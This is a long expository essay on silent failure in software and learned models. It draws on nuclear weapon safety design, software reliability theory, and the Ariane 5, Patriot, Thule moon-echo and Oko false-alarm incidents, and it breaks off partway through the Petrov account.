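# Silent failure on unfamiliar inputs: learned models compared with untested software

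## What it means for a component to fail predictably

A system fails silently when it produces a wrong output with no signal to distinguish it from a right one. Conventional software can do this when it reaches a combination of inputs and stored values that nobody tested. Learned models, such as those that recognize images or write text, can do it on inputs unlike the examples they were trained on. These failures matter most where a component has to fail predictably, meaning that engineers know beforehand what it will do once conditions leave its normal range. Nuclear weapon safety is a useful example of what this requires, because its designers set out to get exactly this property and did it without software.

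### Weak links and strong links

Early American nuclear weapons carried little risk of an accidental nuclear explosion because crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. From the late 1950s designers sealed the material inside, and safety then depended on switches and wiring. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) reports that engineers at the time assumed a fire would melt soldered joints and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. In effect, they were relying on accident damage to make the weapon safe. They built large probability models on such assumptions, some of which had no technical basis. A short to ground, for example, might spread the damage instead.

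In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. One had four safety mechanisms. The breakup and the fall damaged or activated three, as Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (2014), and a single low-voltage switch kept the firing signal from the explosives. Part of the trouble was that a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft undergoes much the same changes in acceleration and pressure as one dropped on purpose, so sensors for those quantities could not distinguish the two.

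Seven years later Carl Walske, a Defense Department official, limited the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. Safety engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, concluded that a weapon's past safety record could not show whether it met these limits, because too few weapons had been through accidents and the space of possible accidents was, in Weaver's words, "too vast". The results of their own experiments were worse than they expected. Circuit boards could melt and short to new places, and an impact could force a switch closed.

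Their approach rests on three measures, which *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) defines briefly. Isolation is the predictable separation of weapon elements from energy that could operate them. Incompatibility is the use of energy or information that nothing will duplicate by accident. Inoperability is the predictable inability of weapon elements to function.

In a nuclear weapon, a barrier encloses the parts needed for detonation. Energy reaches them through a "strong link", a rugged mechanical switch that lets it pass only after receiving one particular pattern of signals, often twenty-four steps long. Most strong links lock after a single wrong pattern. No barrier survives every fire, so designers also include a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a much lower level of heat or shock than the barrier does. Often it is the capacitor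 that stores the firing energy. In a jet-fuel fire, the capacitor's materials melt, making the weapon inoperable before the strong link gives way. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) compares the weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to melt long before the steel head around it.

The designers therefore need the weak link to fail at a lower temperature than the strong link and the barrier, and they need the parts to be exposed to the same heat. They do not need to know how the fire began or what else is burning. Donnell calls a response predictable only if it depends on attributes that engineers can identify, analyze, test, control and verify, and he bases the weak link on what he calls first principles of physics and chemistry, such as melting temperature. An engineer can measure that temperature in a furnace, and the measurement also applies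 to fires that nobody described in advance. The parts may not share the same heat, however. Plummer and Greenwood report that in the first generation of these devices the capacitor was not always close to the strong link, and a local hot spot could compromise the strong link first.

Testing plays only a limited part in making failure predictable. Donnell says it is impossible to "test-in" safety, and Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, calculates that roughly 700 tests without a failure give only 50% confidence that one safety subsystem fails no more than once in a thousand times, and only under one particular set of conditions. If the true chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 700 successes in a row is 0.999 to the power 700, or about one half. To claim one in a million, designers combine two subsystems at one in a thousand each, which is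 legitimate only if the two fail from independent causes. Brewer acknowledges that Sandia asserts these figures on the basis of first principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment, since no test program could prove them.

Software has no place in this scheme. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) credits the safety record partly to designers' use of simple mechanical systems and avoidance of software in preventing accidental detonation. She also holds that nobody can assure AI well enough for nuclear command. British practice is similar. In *Chasing the Black Swan*, Jones (2023), of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds the United Kingdom's warheads, wants microelectronics, firmware and software "clearly decoupled from the primary safety arguments". Plummer and Greenwood explain that strong links have stayed mechanical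 because mechanical devices are predictable and deterministic. That cannot be the whole explanation, since an ordinary program is also deterministic and produces the same result from the same state and input.

### Analog, discrete and hybrid systems

David Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of software for military aircraft, gave a better explanation. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned American defense against ballistic missiles, and submitted eight essays with his letter. The first, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), explains why software is unreliable and divides engineered systems into three types. The components of an analog system have infinitely many stable states over a broad operating range, and continuous functions describe the system's behavior. Small changes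 in the input then cause small changes in the output, so the system can contain "no hidden surprises". An engineer who keeps every component within its range can measure the system's behavior at some inputs and trust its behavior at the inputs in between.

This slightly overstates what continuity guarantees, since continuity alone doesn't limit how steeply an output may change. Engineers also rely on knowing how steep a given component's response is. The argument applies only within the operating range. Engineers can reason the same way about a weak link beyond that range, because it fails through a physical event at a known temperature.

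A discrete system has a finite number of stable states. Before digital computers, that number was usually small, and engineers could make up for the lack of mathematical tools by testing every state. A panel of ten two-position switches has 1,024 (2¹⁰) settings, which a technician can test in an afternoon. A hybrid system combines discrete and continuous behavior. For example, a circuit with a few diodes has a small number of discrete operating modes and behaves continuously within each, so an engineer can list the modes and analyze them one at a time.

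A program that stores ten 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰ possible combinations of values, around 10⁹⁶, which is far too many to test. Computer hardware also has a vast number of states, but manufacturers assemble most of it from many copies of small circuits, each of which they can test exhaustively. Programs seldom have such repetition. Testers also can't assume that a program that handles one input correctly will handle a similar one correctly. An instruction that begins "if the amount is at least 5,000" may send 4,999 and 5,000 down entirely different paths. Parnas called this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove. He saw two partial remedies, dividing programs into small modules and using mathematical logic in place of continuous mathematics, but in 1985 he thought the second was still far from handling even small systems.

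### Programs, states, and the path to a failure

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out on inputs and stored values. Its state at a given moment is those stored values and the point it has reached in the instructions. A specification is a statement, independent of the program, of what the program should do in each case. People can call an output wrong only by comparing it with such a standard, though Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, allow that the standard may be an unwritten expectation.

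*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant until something activates it.

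Suppose a program in a machine room receives one temperature reading a second from a sensor, displays the average over the last minute, and sounds an alarm if that average exceeds 80 degrees. The program is supposed to average the readings it receives, but the programmer wrote code that adds them up and always divides by sixty. This fault stays dormant as long as all sixty readings arrive. One day a loose cable drops ten of them while the room is at 90 degrees. The program adds fifty readings of 90, divides by sixty and stores 75. The stored value is an error. If fresh readings replace it before the program uses it, the error causes no failure, and Avižienis and colleagues note that this is true of many errors. If the display shows 75 and the alarm stays silent, the monitor has failed.

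The program has also failed silently, since 75 degrees is an ordinary temperature. A tester who tried thousands of complete minutes and no incomplete ones would have passed it. The incomplete minute is an untested state, meaning a combination of inputs and stored values that the program can reach but that no test has exercised. More tests help only up to a point, for reasons that Littlewood and Strigini worked out for software that must almost never fail. A program can also fail while doing what its specification requires, if the specification is inadequate, and Avižienis and colleagues include this case in their definition of failure.

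### Learned models

In the monitor a person wrote the rule, mistaken divisor included. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the rule. A learned model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and developers obtain the values of those numbers by fitting them to examples. In the supervised form of learning each example pairs an input $x_i$ with the desired output $y_i$. Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average error on the $N$ examples small:

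$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model and $L$ measures how far its output is from the desired one. The standard method is gradient descent, described in *The New Associationism* (2026). It starts from some setting of the parameters, computes which direction to adjust them in to reduce the current errors on the training data, moves them that way, and repeats. In a deep neural network, the most common type of model today, the parameters are the weights of the connections between many layers of simple computing units.

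*Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) points out that an image classifier is learned from a finite set of examples, but the resulting function acts on every possible input. The model will return an output for any image of the right size, even one that resembles nothing in the training set.

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose a warning satellite carries a heat sensor, and a classifier sorts its images into missile plumes, wildfires and sunlit clouds. The last layer of the network produces a raw score $q_i$ for each class, known as a logit. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

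$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{q_j}}$$

Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, then divides each value by their total so that they add up to 1. For one image, the numbers might be as follows.

| Class | Raw score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile plume | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| Wildfire | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
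| Sunlit cloud | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The classifier answers "missile plume" with a confidence of 0.844, which is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Scores of 103, 101 and 100 would give the same three probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) accurately describes each number as something that users interpret as the probability of a class. The formula guarantees that the numbers are positive and sum to 1, but finding out whether 84% of the answers with that confidence are right requires measurement.

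If the sensor picks up a burning gas pipeline, which appears nowhere in the training examples and belongs to none of the network's classes, the network still computes three scores, and softmax still turns them into three probabilities that sum to 1. An engineer cannot look up those numbers in advance, as one could a melting point. Reading the code is little help either. A careful reader could have found the division by sixty in the monitor's code, but developers arrive at a learned model's behavior by experiment, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider its inner workings too opaque for the kind of understanding that strong assurance needs.

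Is a model's wrong answer about the pipeline the same problem as the monitor's wrong answer in an untested state, or a different and harder one? Can a model, or another component watching it, warn that an input is unfamiliar?

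## Untested states in conventional software

The monitor's incomplete minute was one of a great many untested states. Let $R$ be the set of all pairs $(x, s)$ that a program can reach, where $x$ is an input and $s$ is everything the program has stored when that input arrives. Let $T$ be the set of pairs that testers have run. The untested states are the pairs in $R$ that are not in $T$. The definition includes $s$ because the same input can lead to a right or wrong answer depending on what the program has stored. An untested state can still work correctly, as the monitor does in countless full minutes that nobody ever tried.

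Almost all states stay untested, even in very small programs. A program that stores nothing and takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Adding a third 32-bit number would raise that to roughly 2.5 trillion years. Someone also has to decide whether each answer is right.

Testers therefore run a tiny sample of the states and need some reason to believe that the rest will behave like it. Musa and Ackerman (1989) point out in *Quantifying Software Validation* that an input that works may differ from one that fails by only a single bit out of thousands.

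### How testers choose what to run

One approach is to measure coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests have executed. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes the measures that the aviation industry uses. A weak one, statement coverage, requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. In the tutorial's example, one line divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y is 0, and the next adds 1 to z if z is 2 or y is greater than 1. A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 executes every statement. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the same test would still execute every statement and give the same result.

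Decision coverage, often called branch coverage, requires every decision in the program to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The table shows the results of three tests on the decision "A or B" and on three incorrect versions of it.

| Test | A or B (correct) | A only | B only | A and B |
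|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B false | true | true | false | false |
| A false, B true | true | false | true | false |
| A false, B false | false | false | false | false |

The top and bottom rows together achieve decision coverage, but a program that ignored B would pass both and fail the middle row. For a decision with *n* conditions, MC/DC usually needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. One of the tutorial's authors examined five airborne systems and found two expressions with 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, trying all the combinations of 36 inputs would take about 22 years.

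Coverage rests on the assumption that code which has run correctly once will run correctly on other values. The monitor is a counterexample. Testing it on one full hot minute and one full cool minute would execute the division by sixty and both outcomes of its only decision, whether to sound the alarm, so the faulty program would score 100% on every one of these measures. Coverage also cannot reveal missing code, such as the line that should have counted the readings. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that tests written from the code cannot find a requirement that the programmer forgot. Aviation practice therefore derives the tests from the requirements and uses coverage to find what those tests missed. In a recent case, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the widely used video encoding and decoding program FFmpeg contained a security flaw for 16 years in a line that automated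 testing tools had executed five million times. One of the company's AI models found the flaw.

Testers also group inputs that they expect the program to treat alike, and try a few values from each group, usually including the edges. For the monitor, they might choose averages below, at and above 80 degrees. This works if the program divides inputs the same way the tester does. But testers base their groups on the specification, and a program can have boundaries that aren't in the specification, such as the largest number that fits in a storage location. A tester thinking about temperatures would have little reason to separate complete minutes from incomplete ones.

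Testers can also imitate actual use. Musa and Ackerman define the operational profile as the inputs a program receives together with their relative frequencies, and they select tests in those proportions. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues distinguish this operational testing, which aims to measure a program's reliability, from "debug testing", which looks for faults to remove. Operational testing has the advantage of producing a numerical estimate of reliability. In Musa and Ackerman's worked example, a system had failed 98 times in about 11 hours of processor time while programmers corrected the faults, and their model gave 95% confidence that it was now failing no more than 1.467 times an hour.

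That number is accurate only if the test profile matches the profile in use. If they differ, the size of the error depends on where the faults are.

### Failure regions

The failure region of a fault is the set of inputs on which it makes the program give a wrong result. Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied 30 known faults in two programs written to decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor. For each fault, he started from an input that caused a failure, varied two of its values at a time, and plotted where the program failed. For all 30 faults, the failures formed connected patches instead of scattered points, and many of the patches were angular and elongated.

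Bishop gives several reasons to expect this. A programmer may put the boundary between two calculations in the wrong place, leave a boundary out, or use too little precision for small values, and each mistake causes errors across a range of neighboring values. Later steps can hide some of these errors. For example, if a program takes the larger of two numbers, an error in the smaller one makes no difference as long as it stays the smaller. Where the earlier steps are discontinuous, one fault can produce several separate patches of errors.

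Neighboring inputs often succeed or fail together, so software is not quite as erratic as the single-bit warning suggests. But the tester doesn't know where the edges of the patches are, and even a large patch can be hard to hit. One fault Bishop studied filled entire plots, yet under random inputs it made the program fail only about once in 10,000 cycles, because the failure depended on a few variables taking particular values. He acknowledges that the application was fairly simple and that many of the faults were large ones programmers had caught during development, so the faults that survive into service may be different.

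Failure regions explain why the operational profile matters. Suppose a program fails on readings above 100 degrees, and one reading in a million is that high. If a hot summer raises the proportion to one in a thousand, the program will fail a thousand times as often, with no change to its code. Bishop notes that where normal operation lies close to a failure region, even a small shift in the inputs can have a large effect.

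Bishop also found that a period without failures can be misleading. In most real-time systems, the inputs change only slightly from one cycle to the next. When he simulated this by moving the inputs in small random steps, the chance of failure fell as the time since the last failure grew, because the inputs had moved away from the faulty region and not because the programs had improved. By his analysis, faster-changing inputs also shorten the intervals between failures, so such software may be most likely to fail when external conditions are changing quickly.

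### What failure-free running can support

The most demanding applications need failure rates far below those in these examples. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use the example of civil airliners, which are required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure from a single system, and each aircraft has many systems.

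Littlewood and Strigini explain why software can't be tested the way a mechanical engineer tests a part, by applying a heavier load than it will meet in service and concluding that it will survive the lighter one. Like Parnas, they hold that because software is discontinuous, success on two inputs doesn't show that it will work on the inputs between them. They add that software failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress, so a tester can't make up for a short test by making it harsher. They also observed that nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment is for a program, so nobody could use reliability measured in one environment to work out reliability in another.

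Removing faults as they appear improves reliability by less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early and the ones left behind are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reproduces the table behind this figure, which comes from problem reports on nine IBM products. In each product, between 31% and 34% of the faults were in this rarest class. A given fault of this kind will probably never appear on a single machine, but across 5,000 running machines it will appear about once a year, and a large product may contain many such faults. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of execution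 to 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds, so nearly twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable.

Suppose that the faults have stopped appearing, and the program has now run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini work out how much confidence this justifies. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$, so the chance of surviving $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. They represent an observer who knows nothing about the program by treating all values of $\lambda$ as equally plausible beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, the observer's belief in each value after the test is proportional to the chance that it would have produced the failure-free run, $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Scaling these beliefs to add up to 1 gives the density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is then the average of $e^{-\lambda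 t}$ over those beliefs:

$$R(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$ this equals one half, so after a failure-free run of any length, the odds of another run as long are even. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in a billion hours on average. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, testers must already have observed a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. If they stop after one failure-free year (8,766 hours), the chance of a failure during the next ten-hour flight is 10/8,776, or about 1 in 880, while the target allows 1 in 100 million.

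Littlewood and Strigini admit that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, since the developers may have good methods and long experience, so they also consider an observer with some prior confidence. The target is now even odds of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, an observer who reaches the target after the test must already have seen a 46% chance of such a run before it began, so nearly all of the confidence came from other sources. A good track record doesn't supply that confidence either. If a development method has succeeded on all ten previous projects, the same style of reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next.

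Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA by counting inputs. If each input has a chance $p$ of causing a failure and the program handles $K$ inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

$$P(t) = 1 - (1 - p)^{Kt}$$

Flight-control software might handle ten inputs a second. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, the failure probability per input, $p$, has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years.

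Butler and Finelli considered ways to shorten the testing. A program that receives one input a day, which testers can check in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing, but few critical control systems receive inputs so rarely. Correcting faults until the failure rate falls far enough doesn't help. From a trend fitted to data from one experimental program, they estimated that the last fault that needed correcting would take about 340,000 years to appear. If several separately written versions run together and vote, testers must still show that the versions hardly ever fail together, which takes just as long.

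All of these calculations are optimistic, because they assume that the tests resemble actual use and that the chance of failure stays constant. Bishop's experiments show that the chance of failure can change even when nobody has altered the program. One response is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry forbade designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers also had to rely on separate safety mechanisms. Another response is mathematical proof, which can cover states that no test has reached. But a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be incomplete.

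### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the European launcher Ariane 5 made its first flight. Its guidance depended on two inertial reference systems, units that measure a rocket's attitude and movements, with one active and the other on standby. They had identical hardware and software, and their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. About thirty seconds after lift-off, both units shut down within a fraction of a second of each other. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles sharply to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered, began to break up under the aerodynamic load, and destroyed itself, as designed, at an altitude of about 4 kilometers.

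The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to one instruction, which converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit signed integer, a type that can't exceed 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and Ariane 5 gained it five times as fast as Ariane 4. When the number passed the limit, the software raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an operation.

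Engineers had looked for this kind of problem and identified seven variables that might overflow in conversion. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. They reasoned that these three values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was true on Ariane 4. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning.

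The instruction was serving no useful purpose. It belonged to a function that aligns the unit before launch, but an old Ariane 4 requirement kept that function running for about forty seconds of flight. This feature let the crew restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. The crew had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepares for launch differently and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two launchers would have the same software.

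Two kinds of test could have revealed the fault. The supplier could have fed the unit simulated signals for the new trajectory, but the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier was not required to test for it. The project could also have connected the real units to its many simulations of complete flights. It had planned to do this, but in 1992 it decided to use a software model of the units instead, partly on the grounds that the real ones had already qualified. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the real software with the actual trajectory.

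The software's good record on Ariane 4 was evidence that it worked on Ariane 4 flights, but not that it could handle a value those flights could not produce. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem, which arises when a program moves to a new environment. The limit of 32,767 was also a hidden dividing line, set by the programmers' choice of storage format.

The computer where the failure began detected the exception immediately. As its specification required, it reported a failure, stored the circumstances in memory, and shut down its processor. This is a sensible response to a random hardware breakdown, because the spare unit will almost certainly be healthy. Here the spare ran the same software and had encountered the same velocity, so it had already shut down. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The rocket lacked a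 suitable fallback, an action to take once a component can no longer be trusted. The Board recommended that such units keep sending their best estimates whatever happens. It also wanted suppliers to declare the operating limits of each critical device, which would have exposed the mismatch with the new trajectory before launch.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

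When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The system then processed only the signals from a window around that position, called the range gate. An object inside the window confirmed that a Scud was coming. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the prediction required converting that count into seconds with 24-bit precision. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so each tick added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second.

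| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target lay outside the window. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Patriot's designers had expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to move often, operating for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia its crews left it running in a fixed position, and the Scuds flew at more than twice the speed of the targets it was built for. The failure also depended on a stored value, the clock count. A battery that had just restarted would have put its window in the right place for the same Scud, so no number of short test engagements would have exposed the problem. The Army has since run an endurance test.

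Unlike the overflow on Ariane 5, this error grew linearly with running time, much as Parnas described for analog systems, so a single measurement was enough to predict the rest. The Army had one two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses its target at a shift of 50%, which would take 20 hours at that rate. Army officials did not make this calculation, because they assumed that other users were not running their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, without saying how long that was. Until the new version arrived, users could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on, which took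 60 to 90 seconds.

The battery gave its crew no alarm. Every calculation had finished normally, and the system would also have found an empty window if no missile had been coming. American commanders had portable data recorders that might have revealed the drift, but they chose not to connect them because they feared causing an unexpected shutdown. The computer's memory held the time since the last restart throughout, so once someone had worked out the 20-hour limit, a single comparison would have been enough to trigger a warning.

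## Situations the specification leaves out

The Patriot's computer stored the number that would have exposed its fault. But a program can also go wrong because of something that none of its stored values represents, and testers may then miss the problem however many states they try. It helps to distinguish three gaps: a state that no test reached, a case the specification does not cover, and a condition in the world that the designers did not account for.

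Suppose a program controls the barriers where a road crosses a two-track railway. The specification counts a train as present when its wheels complete an electric circuit through the rails. It requires the program to lower the barriers when a train enters the section around the road, and to raise them when the train leaves on the far side, unless another train is still in the section.

A train enters on one track at the instant a second train leaves on the other. Because of a coding mistake, the program registers only the departure and raises the barriers. This is purely an untested state, because the specification covers it and the designers had thought about two trains, but no tester had tried that timing.

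Another train enters, stops short of the road and backs out again. The designers knew that drivers sometimes do this, and a tester tried it and saw the barriers stay down. But the specification has no rule for a train that leaves the way it came, so the tester could not mark the result right or wrong.

Over the winter, rust builds up on the quieter track and stops a train's wheels from completing the circuit. The program receives the same input as when the track is empty, and testers have run that input thousands of times. The designers did not account for rust, so the program follows the specification and keeps the barriers up while the train goes through the crossing.

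More tests of the program might have caught the coding mistake. Somebody has to decide what the barriers should do for the train that backs out. Neither measure would help with the rust, which the designers could discover only by examining the railway. In real accidents these gaps often occur together. On Ariane 5, the specification omitted the new trajectory, and so the tests did too.

### What a proof of correctness proves

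By 1985 the US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on methods for proving programs correct. In *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox and Stanford, argued that such proofs could not prevent an accidental nuclear war. His reasons apply to any program that acts on the world.

Smith begins with how people build programs. Someone who writes a program to administer a drug has to choose a simplified picture of the patient, in which, for example, the body absorbs the drug in proportion to its weight. The program calculates with that picture. Smith calls this picture a model, in a broader sense than the "learned model" of machine learning.

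A program's picture of the world must omit things, because nobody could calculate with all the world's detail. In the same way, a hospital's blueprint shows the beams but not the proteins in the wood. But the program acts on the actual world, so a drug it administers goes into a whole patient, including whatever the picture left out. Smith gives the example of a traffic light that detects cars by their metal. Bicycles contain too little iron to trigger it, and he once saw the cross-light turn green while a slow tractor was only halfway across the intersection.

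A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. Suppose the specification requires a program to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes a program and proves that it meets this specification, but given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer wanted 2 and 7. If the programmer amends the specification to exclude 1, a program that meets it may still return −1 and −14. Smith wanted his colleagues to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because the proof compares two descriptions that people wrote using the same picture of the world.

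The proof does not relate that picture to the world. Model theory, the branch of logic behind program proofs, covers how descriptions correspond to the picture, but Smith knew of no theory of how the picture corresponds to the world. Simulations have the same limitation, since programmers build them from the same kind of picture.

Designers can add conditions to a specification, but a proof can use only the conditions that somebody has written down. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator. A buyer could demand an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees and forget to demand that the refrigerator not fling out projectiles when the door opens. The buyer also wouldn't want to reject a good refrigerator because a customer had run a toaster inside it. People reading a contract supply such conditions from common sense.

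A proof cannot show that a specification covers every situation, however large a program people can prove correct. In 1985, Smith put the largest such program at several hundred lines. Careful designers might still notice a particular omission, and Smith thought that attempting a proof often exposes muddled assumptions.

### The moon over Thule

Smith opens with an alarm on 5 October 1960 at Thule, Greenland, the first station of the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). The Air Force had issued its requirement for the system in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Ray reports in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, that the system was supposed to aim for 100% reliability and to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena.

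Four antennas at Thule, each 400 feet wide, sent out two flat fans of radar energy, one above the other. When an object rose through them, computers used its position, course and speed to estimate its path and where it would land. The station had been in initial operation for only a few days when the moon rose in front of it.

According to *BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a technician's memoir of the station, the engineers had apparently not considered that the beams were strong enough to reach the moon and return. The moon's echoes took about two seconds, while an echo from the edge of the radar's intended range, some 2,500 nautical miles away, takes about three hundredths of a second. A radar that calculates distance from the time since its most recent pulse would therefore place the moon far too close.

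The echoes set off a level-five alarm, the highest at the time, at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command in Colorado. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the reported certainty of an attack as 99.9%, a figure that does not appear in Ray's account. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap", with bombers poised on runways, but in Ray's version NORAD staff treated the alarm as false because the computers predicted no impacts. The object had also taken 20 minutes to get from the lower fan to the upper one, while planners expected a missile's entire flight to last 33 to 46 minutes. Smith credits common sense, noting that the equipment was new, tensions were not particularly high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

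According to Time, the radars had "worked up to every specification" and "worked too well". Smith made a similar point. He saw no reason to think that a formal proof would have exposed the problem, because if programmers had written a specification and proved that the software met it, both would have relied on a model of the sky that left out the moon. This alarm would have violated a specification that allowed alarms only when missiles were really coming. But to prove that the software met that specification, someone would first have had to describe everything else that can return a radar pulse.

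The designers had the relevant science available. A Pentagon assessment, DDRE (1961), notes that a few years earlier people had considered it remarkable to receive a radar echo from the moon. The requirement also shows that planners had thought about natural causes of false alarms, but they did not connect moon echoes with false alarms. A proof would have helped only if writing it had happened to prompt them to make that connection.

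Engineers fixed the problem quickly once they knew the cause. McManus describes a "Moon Gater", which changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half, so that the receiver was no longer tuned to an echo by the time it came back from the moon. Ray also reports false signals from vehicles driving near the antennas and from test equipment, and later alarms from satellites and their fragments crossing both fans, which continued until engineers installed another modification in July 1961. Almost nothing was in orbit when the Air Force wrote its requirement, so even a complete description of the sky in 1957 would have been out of date within four years.

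### Sunlight over Montana

The moon surprised the designers at Thule, but the Soviet designers of the Oko early-warning satellites had taken precautions against sunlight. The satellites detected the infrared light of missile exhaust. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, explains that they viewed American missile fields at a glancing angle, near the edge of the Earth. A rising missile would stand out against black space, and the long path through the air would weaken sunlight reflected from clouds or snow.

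Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, this system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the satellites' command center outside Moscow. Four more reports followed, and the computer changed its alert from "launch" to "missile strike". Thirty years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he said that the system had rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

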